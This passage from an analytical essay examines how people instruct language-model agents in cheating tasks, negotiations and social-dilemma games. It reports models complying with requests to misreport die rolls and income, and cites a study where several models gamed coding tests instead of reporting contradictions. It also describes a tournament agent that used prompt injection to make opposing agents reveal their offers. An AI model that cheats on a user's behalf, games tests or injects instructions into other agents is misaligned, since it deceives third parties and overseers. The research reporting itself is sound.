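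Compliance differed much more. When the principal wanted full cheating, GPT-4 declared no income in 61% of cases, compared with 26% for human agents. But the working-paper version of *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* also breaks down what agents did when they didn't fully comply.

| Response to a request to declare nothing | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
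| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 was fully honest exactly as often as people were. The gap comes from human agents who compromised by hiding some of the income and paying tax on the rest. This suggests that people soften a dishonest request, while a model carries it out fully or not at all. The difference could matter in a public-goods game, where an agent told to give nothing could give a little, but a one-shot prisoner's dilemma allows only cooperating or defecting.

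All four models complied with most requests for full cheating in the tax task, though less often than in the die-roll task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrongdoing. The strict prohibition at the end of the principal's text again worked best. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

Han and colleagues summarize these studies as showing that delegation makes dishonest behavior more likely. That is fair when delegating is compared with people acting for themselves, as in studies 1 and 2, but too simple when instructing a machine is compared with instructing another person. Written requests to machines were no more dishonest than written requests to people in one task, and only slightly more so in the other. But human and machine agents differed greatly in how often they did as they were told.

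Köbis and colleagues still expect more dishonesty overall, partly because machines make delegating so easy that people will do it more. They acknowledge that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, which could deter some people. In both studies with written instructions, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves next time, including a majority of those who had cheated. Making delegation optional might therefore prevent some of the harm.

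### Have newer models changed?

The compliance rates come from models that developers have since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. The closest recent evidence concerns a different kind of cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment from September and October 2026 that gave models coding tasks they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated in 86% of its attempts. Two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated in 69% and 65%.

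This tests whether a model takes a shortcut its user would not want, rather than whether it obeys a user who asks for one. A model that never games a coding test might still report ten sixes when its user tells it to. But rates ranged from 0% to 86% among models available at the same time, so it would be unwise to assume that the 98% found in January 2025 still describes language models in general.

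### Choosing an instruction is choosing a move

Apart from any effect of guilt, people also have a strategic reason to make selfish requests in a social dilemma. Two principals could each tell an agent to cooperate or defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the agents obey perfectly, and neither principal nor agent can see the other side's instruction, each pair of instructions yields the same payoffs as the corresponding pair of moves.

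Delegation leaves the incentives of the original game unchanged. Asking for defection earns a principal more points whatever the other principal writes, just as defecting does in direct play. More elaborate instructions don't change this. An agent told to cooperate conditionally still has to guess what the other agent will do, so it cooperates with some probability, and a principal who cares only about points does best when that probability is zero.

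Imperfect obedience weakens the incentive without reversing it. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), so defecting is better by 1 + p. If the principal's agent cooperates on a share h of requests to cooperate and on a share k of requests to defect, then

gain from asking for defection = (h − k) × (1 + p)

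The gain is positive if the agent cooperates more often when asked to cooperate than when asked not to. It is zero only if the agent completely ignores the instruction, because then h equals k.

An agent that refuses some selfish requests therefore also reduces what people gain by making them. As an illustration, suppose that agents always cooperate when asked to, and that they obey requests to defect as often as they obeyed requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. If p is 0.6, asking a human agent to defect gains an average of 0.42 × 1.6, or about 0.7 points, while asking GPT-4 gains 0.93 × 1.6, or about 1.5.

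The calculation doesn't predict that people will ask for more defection than they would choose themselves. Many people cooperate in direct play although defecting earns more, and with perfect obedience the payoffs are the same either way. Predicting a change requires another factor, such as moral discomfort. Suppose defecting in person feels as bad to a principal as losing 2 points. Against a partner who cooperates 60% of the time, defecting gains 1.6 points, so she cooperates. If giving a vague instruction halves her discomfort to the equivalent of 1 point, she asks for defection. Someone whose discomfort was equivalent to 4 points would still ask for cooperation, so delegation would change the behavior only of people who were already fairly close to defecting.

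Other models don't assume any change in moral cost. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) keeps people's preferences fixed within each interaction and assumes that AI agents change which actions are available, which affects how others respond and what everyone earns. In that model, a moral AI technology that increases cooperation at first can make cooperative preferences rarer over time, until fewer people want the technology.

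The argument for defection also assumes that the instructions are secret and the game is played only once. If each agent could read the other's instruction, a principal could write "cooperate if the other instruction is word for word the same as this one, and otherwise defect". Two principals who wrote this would get 3 points each, and one who switched to plain defection would get 1. In a ten-round game against an agent playing tit for tat, always defecting earns 14 points and always cooperating earns 30. A principal who knows the length of the game can earn 32 by asking for defection only in the last round, so repetition reduces the temptation to defect but doesn't remove it.

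### Agent design as a game

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz extend this reasoning beyond single instructions. Before two agents meet, their principals have already chosen a model, a prompt, tools and perhaps some extra training. How well each choice turns out depends on what the other principal chose, so the choices themselves form a game. Madmon and Tennenholtz show that a Nash equilibrium of this game, a set of choices from which no player would gain by departing alone, can leave everyone worse off than some other set.

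In the main example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second also decides whether to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Whatever the other party does, the first is better off with the cheap model and the second with the cheap model plus the tool. These choices give each a payoff of 3.90. If both had used expensive models and no tool, the first would have received 3.91 and the second 4.23.

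That has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but a very lopsided one, because the first party would gain only 0.01 from the better outcome. If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party ends up slightly worse off than with no ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a platform that pays people to choose certain designs or charges them for others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a ban on instructions to defect would give both principals 3 points instead of 1, if the platform could enforce it. To deter defection, a charge would have to exceed 2 points, the most a player can gain by defecting. The guardrail results suggest that enforcement through prompt text would be difficult.

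Their data-based example uses recorded bargaining between 13 language models, with each player choosing which model to deploy. In equilibrium, one player picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both players to most of Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for players who follow the recommendation, would raise it by about 30%. No human participants made any of these choices. The work shows that self-interested principals could reach a bad outcome through their own design choices, but it leaves open whether real principals are that self-interested.

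### Lying and defecting

The die-roll and tax results may not carry over to social dilemmas, where acting selfishly doesn't require lying. Someone who reports a 6 after rolling a 3 breaks the task's one rule, but defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is one of the two allowed moves. If people have few moral qualms about defecting, delegating can't reduce them by much, and the large effects seen in the cheating tasks would shrink or disappear in social dilemmas.

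One reply is that many people give up money to cooperate in one-shot games, so something must be holding them back from defecting. It may well be a feeling that defecting is wrong, which could even be stronger than the feeling against cheating in the die-roll task, where no other participant loses anything. But people also cooperate because they expect their partner to, or because they want both players to do well. Delegating to an agent doesn't remove these motives, so people may simply ask it to cooperate.

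The tax task is a little closer to a social dilemma, because the person who cheats takes money from a charity, the Red Cross. Principals intended some cheating in 22% of their instructions, close to the 25% in the die-roll task, so harming a charity didn't put them off much. But the Red Cross makes no move and can't retaliate, and underdeclaring income is still a lie. Köbis and colleagues say that neither task has a social component.

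The gap between human and machine agents could also be smaller in a social dilemma. That gap arose because people balked at lying for someone else. They might not mind defecting for a principal who asked them to, since the rules allow it, and would then obey nearly as often as a model does. Guardrails would be harder to justify too. An operator can reasonably forbid a model to misreport a die roll, but a message saying "you are not permitted to defect" would take away a legitimate move and leave the principal exposed to any partner whose agent had no such message.

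The distinction is often less clear outside the laboratory. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis illustrates the risk with tax returns and fake reviews, which both involve deception. He also mentions pricing and negotiation, where a selfish instruction may be legal but still leave everyone worse off if all sides give it. The most informative experiment for such cases would offer people the same rules, datasets, dials and text boxes in a social dilemma, as Terrucha and Köbis are doing in their research programme.

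## The case that instructions reproduce the person who wrote them

Delegating may hardly change how cooperative or selfish people are on average, contrary to both arguments so far. People may write instructions that are as generous or as tough as they are themselves. The gaps between them could still widen, because some people are better than others at telling a machine what they want.

This prediction is about individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people cooperate in direct play, and 60 agents cooperate when the same 100 people delegate. That supports the third view only if most of the cooperating agents belong to people who cooperated themselves. If 30 of the 60 cooperators have agents that defect, and 30 of the 40 defectors have agents that cooperate, the cooperation rate is still 60%, even though most agents chose the opposite of what their person chose in direct play.

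The main evidence comes from bargaining experiments, in which people's agents haggled over prices and contract terms.

### How haggling differs from a social dilemma

Two people who bargain have partly shared and partly opposed interests. If a seller can get $18,000 for a car elsewhere and a buyer would otherwise pay $22,000 for one like it, both gain from any price in between. Their combined gain is $4,000, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Negotiation researchers call this distributive bargaining. In integrative bargaining, the two sides settle several issues at once and can increase their total gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares mainly about money might sign a longer lease in exchange for a lower rent.

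Being tough in a negotiation is not quite like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side of the car sale can send a soft agent or a hard one. Two soft agents split the $4,000 equally, a hard agent gets $3,000 of it when facing a soft one, and two hard agents never agree.

| | Other agent soft | Other agent hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | $2,000, $2,000 | $1,000, $3,000 |
| **Hard** | $3,000, $1,000 | $0, $0 |

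This is a snowdrift game, in which the best move depends on the other side, unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to a hard agent is a soft one, because $1,000 is better than nothing. A hard agent earns more on average only if more than half of the agents it meets are soft. So a principal who cares only about money may still write a friendly instruction, which makes a friendly instruction weak evidence of a friendly author. Toughness also does less damage than defection does in the prisoner's dilemma, because the total stays at $4,000 unless both agents are hard, while a single defection lowers the total from 6 points to 5.

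### Hundreds of playbooks for one used car

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra set up the sale of a used 2020 Toyota Camry, with a lower limit of $18,000 for the seller and an upper limit of $22,000 for the buyer. Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for a buying agent and one for a selling agent. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. Each participant's bonus was the average gain of their two agents divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the gains equally earned $2. For comparison, other people negotiated the same sale with each other in real time, each as either buyer or seller.

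The researchers told everyone to aim for as much of the $4,000 as possible, so that differences in taste would not affect the results. The experiment therefore tests whether people's agents still get different results when everybody has the same goal, not whether generous people ask their agents to be generous. The results might not differ, since a single model does all the bargaining and could produce nearly identical deals.

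Outcomes with agents were at least as spread out as those of people bargaining for themselves. The available figures are second-hand, from eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers for market research. Its *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* describes what is evidently this experiment, without naming it, with 299 people writing instructions and 304 bargaining directly. It reports that the variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents. The standard deviation was therefore about 8% higher, which is a modest increase. eLLMo also has a commercial reason to stress how much the wording of an instruction matters.

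Agents' results would vary somewhat even if every participant had written the same instructions, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. To separate this randomness from the participants' influence, the researchers had each agent bargain with many others. If chance were the only cause, every participant's average would approach the same figure as the number of negotiations grew, but some participants' agents kept doing better than others. According to eLLMo, who had written the two instructions explained about 73% of the variation in how the gains were divided. Imas and colleagues also converted the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and these explained 63%.

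### The author or the text

These percentages are large, but they don't yet show that an instruction reproduces its author. Each participant submitted only one text for each role, so the effect of the person can't be separated from the effect of the text. Someone who happened to write a clever opening offer would look like a skilled negotiator in every match. It would be much better evidence if the same people wrote new instructions a week later and their agents ranked in roughly the same order.

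The other way to test the claim is to separately measure the traits of the people who wrote the instructions and see whether those traits predict the results. According to eLLMo, the traits included demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and delay, behavior in economic games, negotiating experience and performance on a test of reflective thinking. Together they explained 16.9% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. That is respectable for predicting behavior from questionnaires, although a long list of predictors will always explain some variation by chance. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

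The effects of some traits also contradict a simple version of this view. Imas and colleagues report that gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they had when people bargained directly. In eLLMo, for example, women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained themselves, but their selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about their principals' gender, so the difference must have come through the text of the instructions. An agent that does well where its principal would have done badly isn't reproducing how that person bargains. Perhaps some people find it unpleasant to be tough with another person but can easily write a tough instruction. That would fit the argument that delegating lowers moral and social discomfort, though nobody tested this explanation here.

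Delegating may also have made even splits less common across the whole group. eLLMo reports that about 35% of the deals between people were even splits, compared with roughly 14% of those between agents, and concludes that norms of fairness erode when no people are present. Another possible explanation is that people like round numbers, and an even split meant a price of $20,000. A deal between two agents at $19,850 would not count as an even split, though it is almost as fair.

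One group of people negotiated directly and another wrote instructions, so the experiment can compare the groups but can't compare an agent's bargaining with that of the person who instructed it. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment did compare agents with their own principals. It gives the third view only limited support, because agents with written instructions matched their principals' choices only slightly more often than agents given no information about them.

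### Skill at instructing

Imas and colleagues use the term machine fluency for the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's own objective. They compare an instruction to an employment contract. A firm can't foresee everything a salesperson will face, but it can pay a commission, which gives the salesperson a reason to make good decisions in cases the contract doesn't cover. A language model earns nothing from the deal, so the person instructing it has only words to work with. The researchers use the term specification hazard for the danger that the agent will pursue something that person never wanted in cases the instruction doesn't cover. An agent told to get the best deal possible might, for example, try to avoid conflict or finish quickly.

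Researchers found that people vary considerably in machine fluency and that their individual characteristics predict part of it. eLLMo instead equates fluency with the roughly 83% of the variation that the measured characteristics failed to explain. That can't be right, because the unexplained part also includes the effects of luck and unmeasured traits.

Differences in fluency would make the results of a social dilemma harder to interpret. Two people might both want to cooperate conditionally in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One writes "cooperate in round one, then copy whatever they did last". The other writes "be fair, but don't let them walk all over you", and the agent defects in the first round as a precaution. A researcher who sees only the moves will conclude that the second person is less cooperative. Everybody in the car market had the same goal, so a consistently poor result suggested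 a poor instruction. In a social dilemma, it could also mean that the person wanted something else, and the researcher would have to ask them to find out.

Fluency could also affect what people are willing to ask for. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, asking for defection gains a principal (h − k) × (1 + p) points, where h − k measures how strongly the agent's move depends on the request and p is the chance that the other agent cooperates. Suppose p is 0.6, and h − k is 0.9 for a fluent writer and 0.4 for a clumsy one. The fluent writer gains 1.44 points by asking for defection, and the clumsy one 0.64. If both feel a discomfort about asking that is equivalent to losing 1 point, and both know how good they are at instructing, only the fluent writer will ask. Unless skilled people also have stronger scruples, skill could therefore make their requests more selfish, as well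 as adding noise around people's intentions.

### Why the ruthless agents lost

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tournament for written instructions. The 253 participants reported in an early version of the paper were recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. They first practiced on the sale of a used lamp and then saw how their agents did in an undisclosed negotiation over a table. They then had five days to refine their instructions for the final, where every agent faced every other in three negotiations, over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

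All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers chose partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. They judged agents by how much they claimed for themselves, how much total value they created, how quickly they finished and the impression they left on the other side. The prizes were public recognition, a training course and admission to a conference. As in the car market, participants were trying to do well by a fixed standard, so the researchers did not learn what participants would have wanted for its own sake.

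Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. To test this, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each instruction from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. As a check, one of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions. The results for warm agents depend heavily on whether one counts negotiations that ended without a deal.

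| Outcome for warmer agents | All negotiations | Only those with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | |
| Total value created, rental and job | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own points, rental and job | Higher | Lower |

Warm agents did better mainly because they reached more agreements. They got less per agreement, while dominant agents, whose instructions emphasized assertiveness, got more. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and takes 45 points per deal averages 40.5 points per negotiation. A ruthless agent that closes 60% and takes 55 points per deal averages 33. It would need 67.5 points per deal to match the warm agent.

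The results for completed deals probably also overstate how well ruthless agents do, because they exclude negotiations in which a ruthless agent failed to reach a deal. The deals that remain are likely to be those in which the other side gave way easily.

How well warmth works will depend on the other entrants. In the soft-and-hard example, a soft agent does better than a hard one when most opponents are hard. If many entrants expected ruthlessness to win and wrote their instructions accordingly, they gave warm agents an advantage. The researchers had also told every agent that it could walk away, which makes a breakdown more likely. Jared Curhan, who co-wrote the paper, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

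The warmth scores describe the instructions, not the people who wrote them. A kind person may have written a ruthless instruction because that seemed the way to win, and a selfish person may have written a polite one after working out that politeness helps secure deals. The tournament therefore shows that differences between instructions affect outcomes, which the third view requires, but not that warm people write the warm instructions.

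The instructions for two of the agents are good examples of machine fluency. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means sending the other agent a message that its model obeys as if the message came from its own principal. The message got opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. This trick would rarely work on people, but opponents rated the agent among the worst 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall ranking. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations was instructed to analyze its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and to keep that analysis hidden. It also left the second-best impression of any agent.

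Knowing such tricks would help much less in a standard prisoner's dilemma, where the agents exchange no messages that could carry an injection and the best move takes a few seconds to work out. Differences in skill should therefore matter less in simple one-shot games than in bargaining, repeated games or games with conversation.

### A market in which style hardly mattered

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the main evidence against this view. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent received its person's answers in a standing prompt. The agents posted listings and haggled with each other in the company's Slack workspace, with no further human involvement. Each participant had $100 to spend, and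 the participants exchanged the goods afterwards. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run determined what people exchanged. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Some participants had asked for friendliness because they would be dealing with colleagues, while others had asked for hard bargaining and lowball offers. Claude read the interviews and classified which participants had asked for aggression. Asking for aggression made no statistically significant difference to whether their items sold, their sale prices after adjusting for asking prices, or what buyers paid, but the choice of model did make a difference.

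| Outcome | Aggressive instruction | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 points (not significant) | +6.6 points (not significant) |
| Price received by seller | +$0.95 after adjustment (not significant) | +$2.68 |
| Price paid by buyer | +$0.56 (not significant) | −$2.45 |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars was a fairly large amount. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. In one pair of runs, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

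The agents followed at least some of their instructions. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions in this experiment, but acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues.

But the evidence on style is much less precise than the evidence on models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare the same person, and often the same item, under both. People chose their own style, and aggressive and friendly sellers were selling different things. The published estimate and its p-value imply a rough 95% range for the effect of aggressive instructions on the price a buyer paid, from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. The estimated effects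 of style and model on the chance of a sale are nearly the same size. Anthropic therefore found no clear effect of style, but it did not show that style has no effect.

The adjustment for asking prices may also remove part of the effect that the third view describes. Aggressive sellers' items went for roughly $6 more, but most of that gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for in their interviews, about $26 higher on average. The adjustment is correct if those sellers simply owned better things, but hard bargainers also ask for high prices. An instruction can convey its author's toughness through a number as well as through a phrase like "negotiate hard", and in that case the adjusted result would suggest only that the phrase is useless.

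The two studies had different results for models as well as instructions. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference in the car market. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a small effect in another study, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. In Project Deal, the saving from using Opus was about 12% of the average price. The tasks may explain some of this difference. A playbook for buying one car with a known price range can cover nearly every step, which leaves little for a better model to improve. In Project Deal, an agent had to search more than 500 listings, judge what they were worth and find a partner, based only on a short conversation.

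The most important difference between the car market and Project Deal may be the interview. Participants in the car market wrote their own instructions, so a poor writer got a poorly instructed agent. In Project Deal, a model interviewed participants, and their answers went into a prompt they didn't have to write. That would hide many differences in machine fluency, and it could also reduce differences in personality if the interviewer asks everyone much the same questions. People's results would then depend more on which model they had, and they might not notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

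## Do people ask an agent for less cooperation than they would choose themselves?

According to the first view, people who instruct an agent to play a social dilemma should ask for more cooperation than they would choose when playing directly. According to the second they should ask for less, and according to the third, about the same amount. Only Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis appear to have tested this with written instructions for language models, as part of a larger programme. Their first results don't fit any of the three views well.

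Terrucha worked on the collective-risk experiments, in which delegating sometimes raised contributions, and Köbis worked on the cheating experiments, in which delegating made people less honest. Together they preregistered a programme, with 3,200 planned participants, that compares direct play with required and optional delegation in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

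Terrucha presented the first results in June 2026 at a conference in Shimonoseki, Japan. According to RC Trust, people made more prosocial choices in the dictator game when they delegated than when they played it themselves. In the other three games, delegating reduced cooperation.

### Limits of the first results

A news item that RC Trust published in July 2026 appears to be the only public account of these results. It gives no cooperation rates, so the size of the drop is unclear. Neither the text of the preregistration nor a full paper seems to be public yet.

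The news item also pools the results for the four kinds of agent. Suppose 60% of people cooperate in direct play, while agents directed by rules, goals or training data cooperate 50% of the time and agents with written instructions 60% of the time. If the four groups are equally large, the overall rate with delegation is 52.5%. Delegating would then have reduced cooperation on average, but not among the people who wrote instructions. The pooled result could realistically hide a difference like this, because in the cheating experiments the dial led to far more dishonesty than free text did.

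Even the full data may not show whether people ask for less cooperation in written instructions than they would choose themselves. RC Trust doesn't give the breakdown, but if each of the 3,200 people saw only one game and one kind of agent, an even split would put 200 in each combination. If those 200 played both for themselves and through an agent, and three in ten changed their choice, the researchers could reliably detect a drop in cooperation of about 11 percentage points but would usually miss a drop of 5.

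The same people seem to have played both for themselves and through an agent, since RC Trust reports that they were less likely to delegate again if they had earned more playing for themselves. The order of the tasks therefore matters. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) describes voluntary cooperation as fragile and often declining over time, so if everyone played for themselves first, some of the drop could come from experience. The increase in the dictator game suggests that experience isn't the whole explanation, because there is no obvious reason why practice would make people more generous in that game and less cooperative in the others.

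Another possibility is that people asked for as much cooperation as before and the agents delivered less. RC Trust describes delegation as appearing to shift people's preferences even though they kept full control of the agent. It is safer to infer such a shift from a completed form than from a vague prompt. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. If a model also defects when its instructions are unclear, it would lower the cooperation rate even if no principal wanted that.

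The dictator result could have a similar cause. Atella-Suri and Kube cite work by Capraro and colleagues in which advanced models tended to overestimate how altruistic people are. A model that has to infer what its principal wants might therefore give away too much in the dictator game. Together, the two tendencies could produce generous dictators and uncooperative players in the prisoner's dilemma even if the principals' wishes never changed. They couldn't produce a drop in cooperation among people who entered rules, so separate results for each kind of agent would be a good test of this explanation.

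RC Trust also doesn't specify who the other player was. If people who delegated faced another person's agent, while people who played directly faced a person, the groups differed in whom they faced as well as in whether they delegated. In the bargaining experiments of de Melo and colleagues, acting through an agent made offers more generous, but facing an agent made them less generous by about the same amount. A drop in cooperation could therefore come entirely from facing an agent.

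### Who delegates again

When participants could choose whether to delegate, they treated it as a way to earn money. In all four games, they were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more. RC Trust considers this the most important result.

Agents could become less cooperative over time even if nobody changes their mind about how to play. Agents that defect earn more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so people who gave selfish instructions would more often conclude that delegating had paid off and do it again. Suppose 50 people ask for cooperation and 50 for defection, and 20 of the first group and 35 of the second delegate again. Only 36% of the remaining agents would have cooperative instructions, down from 50%.

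The same pattern is surprising in the dictator game, because a dictator's earnings don't depend on a partner. Delegating can earn more than direct play only if the dictator asks the agent to keep more or the agent keeps more than it should. Those who delegated again because it had earned them more may have been the people who found it easier to keep the money through an agent. They would be a minority, since giving rose on average. Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who involved ChatGPT in a dictator game gave less, but those people had chosen to involve it. Their finding is compatible with the new result if delegation attracts selfish people while making the average person slightly more generous.

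People don't always choose the kind of help that pays best. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three. A language model could recommend moves in one game, comment on the participant's own ideas in another, and take over the turn in a third. Participants earned the most on average when it could take over, but they preferred recommendations. Perhaps people choose the option that earns more only when they can easily see which one does, as they could after playing a simple game both ways.

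Payoff-driven delegation need not be harmful. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model of the collective-risk game, where some players delegate and others don't, picking a ready-made agent is the most beneficial option in the long run. A dependable agent helps its principal in that game by helping the group reach the target, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same tendency to repeat whatever brought a high payoff would work against cooperation.

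### Other experiments in which people write to a model

We know of no other completed experiment in which people write free text for a language model that then plays the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game or the stag hunt for them, and of none at all for the trust game or the public-goods game. Several projects come close, but each lacks some part of the design.

In some experiments, the model advises and the person still makes the move. Atella-Suri and Kube summarize a 2025 experiment by Shen and colleagues in which one of the two players in a trust game or prisoner's dilemma had access to a chatbot. Access didn't significantly change overall cooperation, but players without the chatbot perceived those who had it as more competitive and less warm. Jiang and Ye (2026) registered a larger experiment in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, which was due to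 start in late September 2026 with 500 to 600 participants. Everyone plays a dictator game, a trust game and a public-goods game without help, then plays again, most with the option to consult an AI assistant and the rest without it. Comparing how much the two groups change removes the effect of practice. The researchers will also categorize the prompts and ask participants what they expected others to do.

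Asking for advice commits people to less than giving an order, though, because they can ask a chatbot how to earn the most and then ignore the answer. The prompts show what people wanted to know, and perhaps how they thought about the game, but not what they would have told an agent to do with their money at stake.

In another registered project, the model does make the decision, but the researchers write its instructions. Hua and Innes (2025), in *AI as an Agent*, plan to have ChatGPT 5 act for one of two people in games such as the dictator game. They will vary how much its stated objective includes the other person's interests and whether it has information about the preferences of the person it represents. The experiments should show how a model responds to selfish and generous objectives, but not which objectives people would choose.

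*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines the norms for a language model that accepts or rejects offers on someone's behalf in the ultimatum game, but nobody instructs the model. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an informal tournament announced on the forum LessWrong, entrants write a few paragraphs describing how their agent behaves. Everyone can see every strategy, so an entrant can write a text partly to influence the others. The tournament also doesn't have people play the game themselves for comparison.

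### Why the games might differ

People gave more in the dictator game when they delegated. If delegating simply made them greedier, they should have given less, because a greedy dictator can just keep the money. Delegating might instead make people more cautious, because they trust the other player's agent less than they would trust a person. A dictator doesn't have to trust anyone, so this effect would appear only in the other games. This explanation is conjecture, since no published data from the programme show what participants believed about their partners.

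The table compares the two explanations' predictions with the reported results. The predictions use the games defined earlier, but with a simpler stag hunt. Terrucha and Köbis may have used different payoffs.

| Game | If people care less about the other player | If people trust the other player less | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Less giving | No change | More giving |
| Stag hunt | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | Less cooperation |
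| Prisoner's dilemma | Less cooperation | Less from conditional cooperators | Less cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Less cooperation | More from people who care only about points | Less cooperation |

Caution has its clearest effect in the stag hunt. Suppose both players get 4 points if they cooperate, a player who cooperates alone gets 0, and the safe option always gives 3. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p points on average, so it beats the safe option only if p is above 0.75. A principal who thinks there is an 80% chance that another person will cooperate should cooperate too. If she thinks the chance is only 70% for that person's agent, she should tell her own agent to play safe, even though her preferences are the same.

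People might also cooperate less in the stag hunt because delegating makes them care less about their partner, so a drop in cooperation doesn't prove that they became cautious. Someone who values each of her partner's points at half a point of her own will cooperate whenever she thinks the probability p that her partner cooperates is above 0.5, because a cooperative partner would lose 4 points if she played safe. If delegating made her stop caring about her partner, her threshold would rise to 0.75, so she would switch to the safe option if she still put p at 0.6.

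The same ambiguity arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust matters only for people who care about something besides their own points. Take a conditional cooperator who feels bad about defecting, but only if the partner cooperated. If that feeling is equivalent to losing g points, and g is more than 2, she cooperates when

p > 1 / (g − 1)

With g at 3, she cooperates only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate. She will cooperate if she puts the chance at 60% and defect if she puts it at 40%. But she will also defect at 60% if delegating reduces her guilt, g, to 2.5, because that raises the threshold to 67%. Less trust and less guilt can therefore both lead her to defect, and putting a machine between two people could easily cause either.

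Caution does not easily explain the snowdrift game result, because the best reply to a defector in that game is to cooperate. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 1 + 2p points on average and defecting earns 5p, so cooperating is better when p is below one third. Lower trust should therefore make people who care only about points cooperate more, but the programme found less cooperation.

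The explanation can still hold if people strongly dislike being the only one who cooperates. Suppose cooperating alone feels as bad as losing 2 points, and exploiting a cooperator feels as bad as losing 3. Such a person cooperates only if p is above 0.5, so lower trust would make her defect. Many people probably hate being taken advantage of. But the explanation then depends on an assumption about feelings as well as one about trust, and neither can be tested with the first results.

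Delegating might instead make people think harder about what earns the most. In each of these three games, anyone who thinks the partner will cooperate with a probability between one third and three quarters can expect to earn more by not cooperating. People who work this out before writing an instruction would cooperate less without becoming greedier or less trusting. That would fit RC Trust's description of delegation as a payoff-driven strategy. It would also contradict the hope, common to the collective-risk and bargaining work, that planning ahead leads people to a principle of fairness. But this explanation doesn't account for why dictators gave more, since it takes very little thought to see that keeping everything pays best.

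None of these mechanisms alone explains all four results. Delegating could have made people both more generous and more wary, with wariness having the larger effect whenever there was a partner to worry about. But the results give only the direction of the effect in each game, so it's easy to invent combinations that fit, and I wouldn't put much weight on any of them until the rates are public.

### Telling greed from caution

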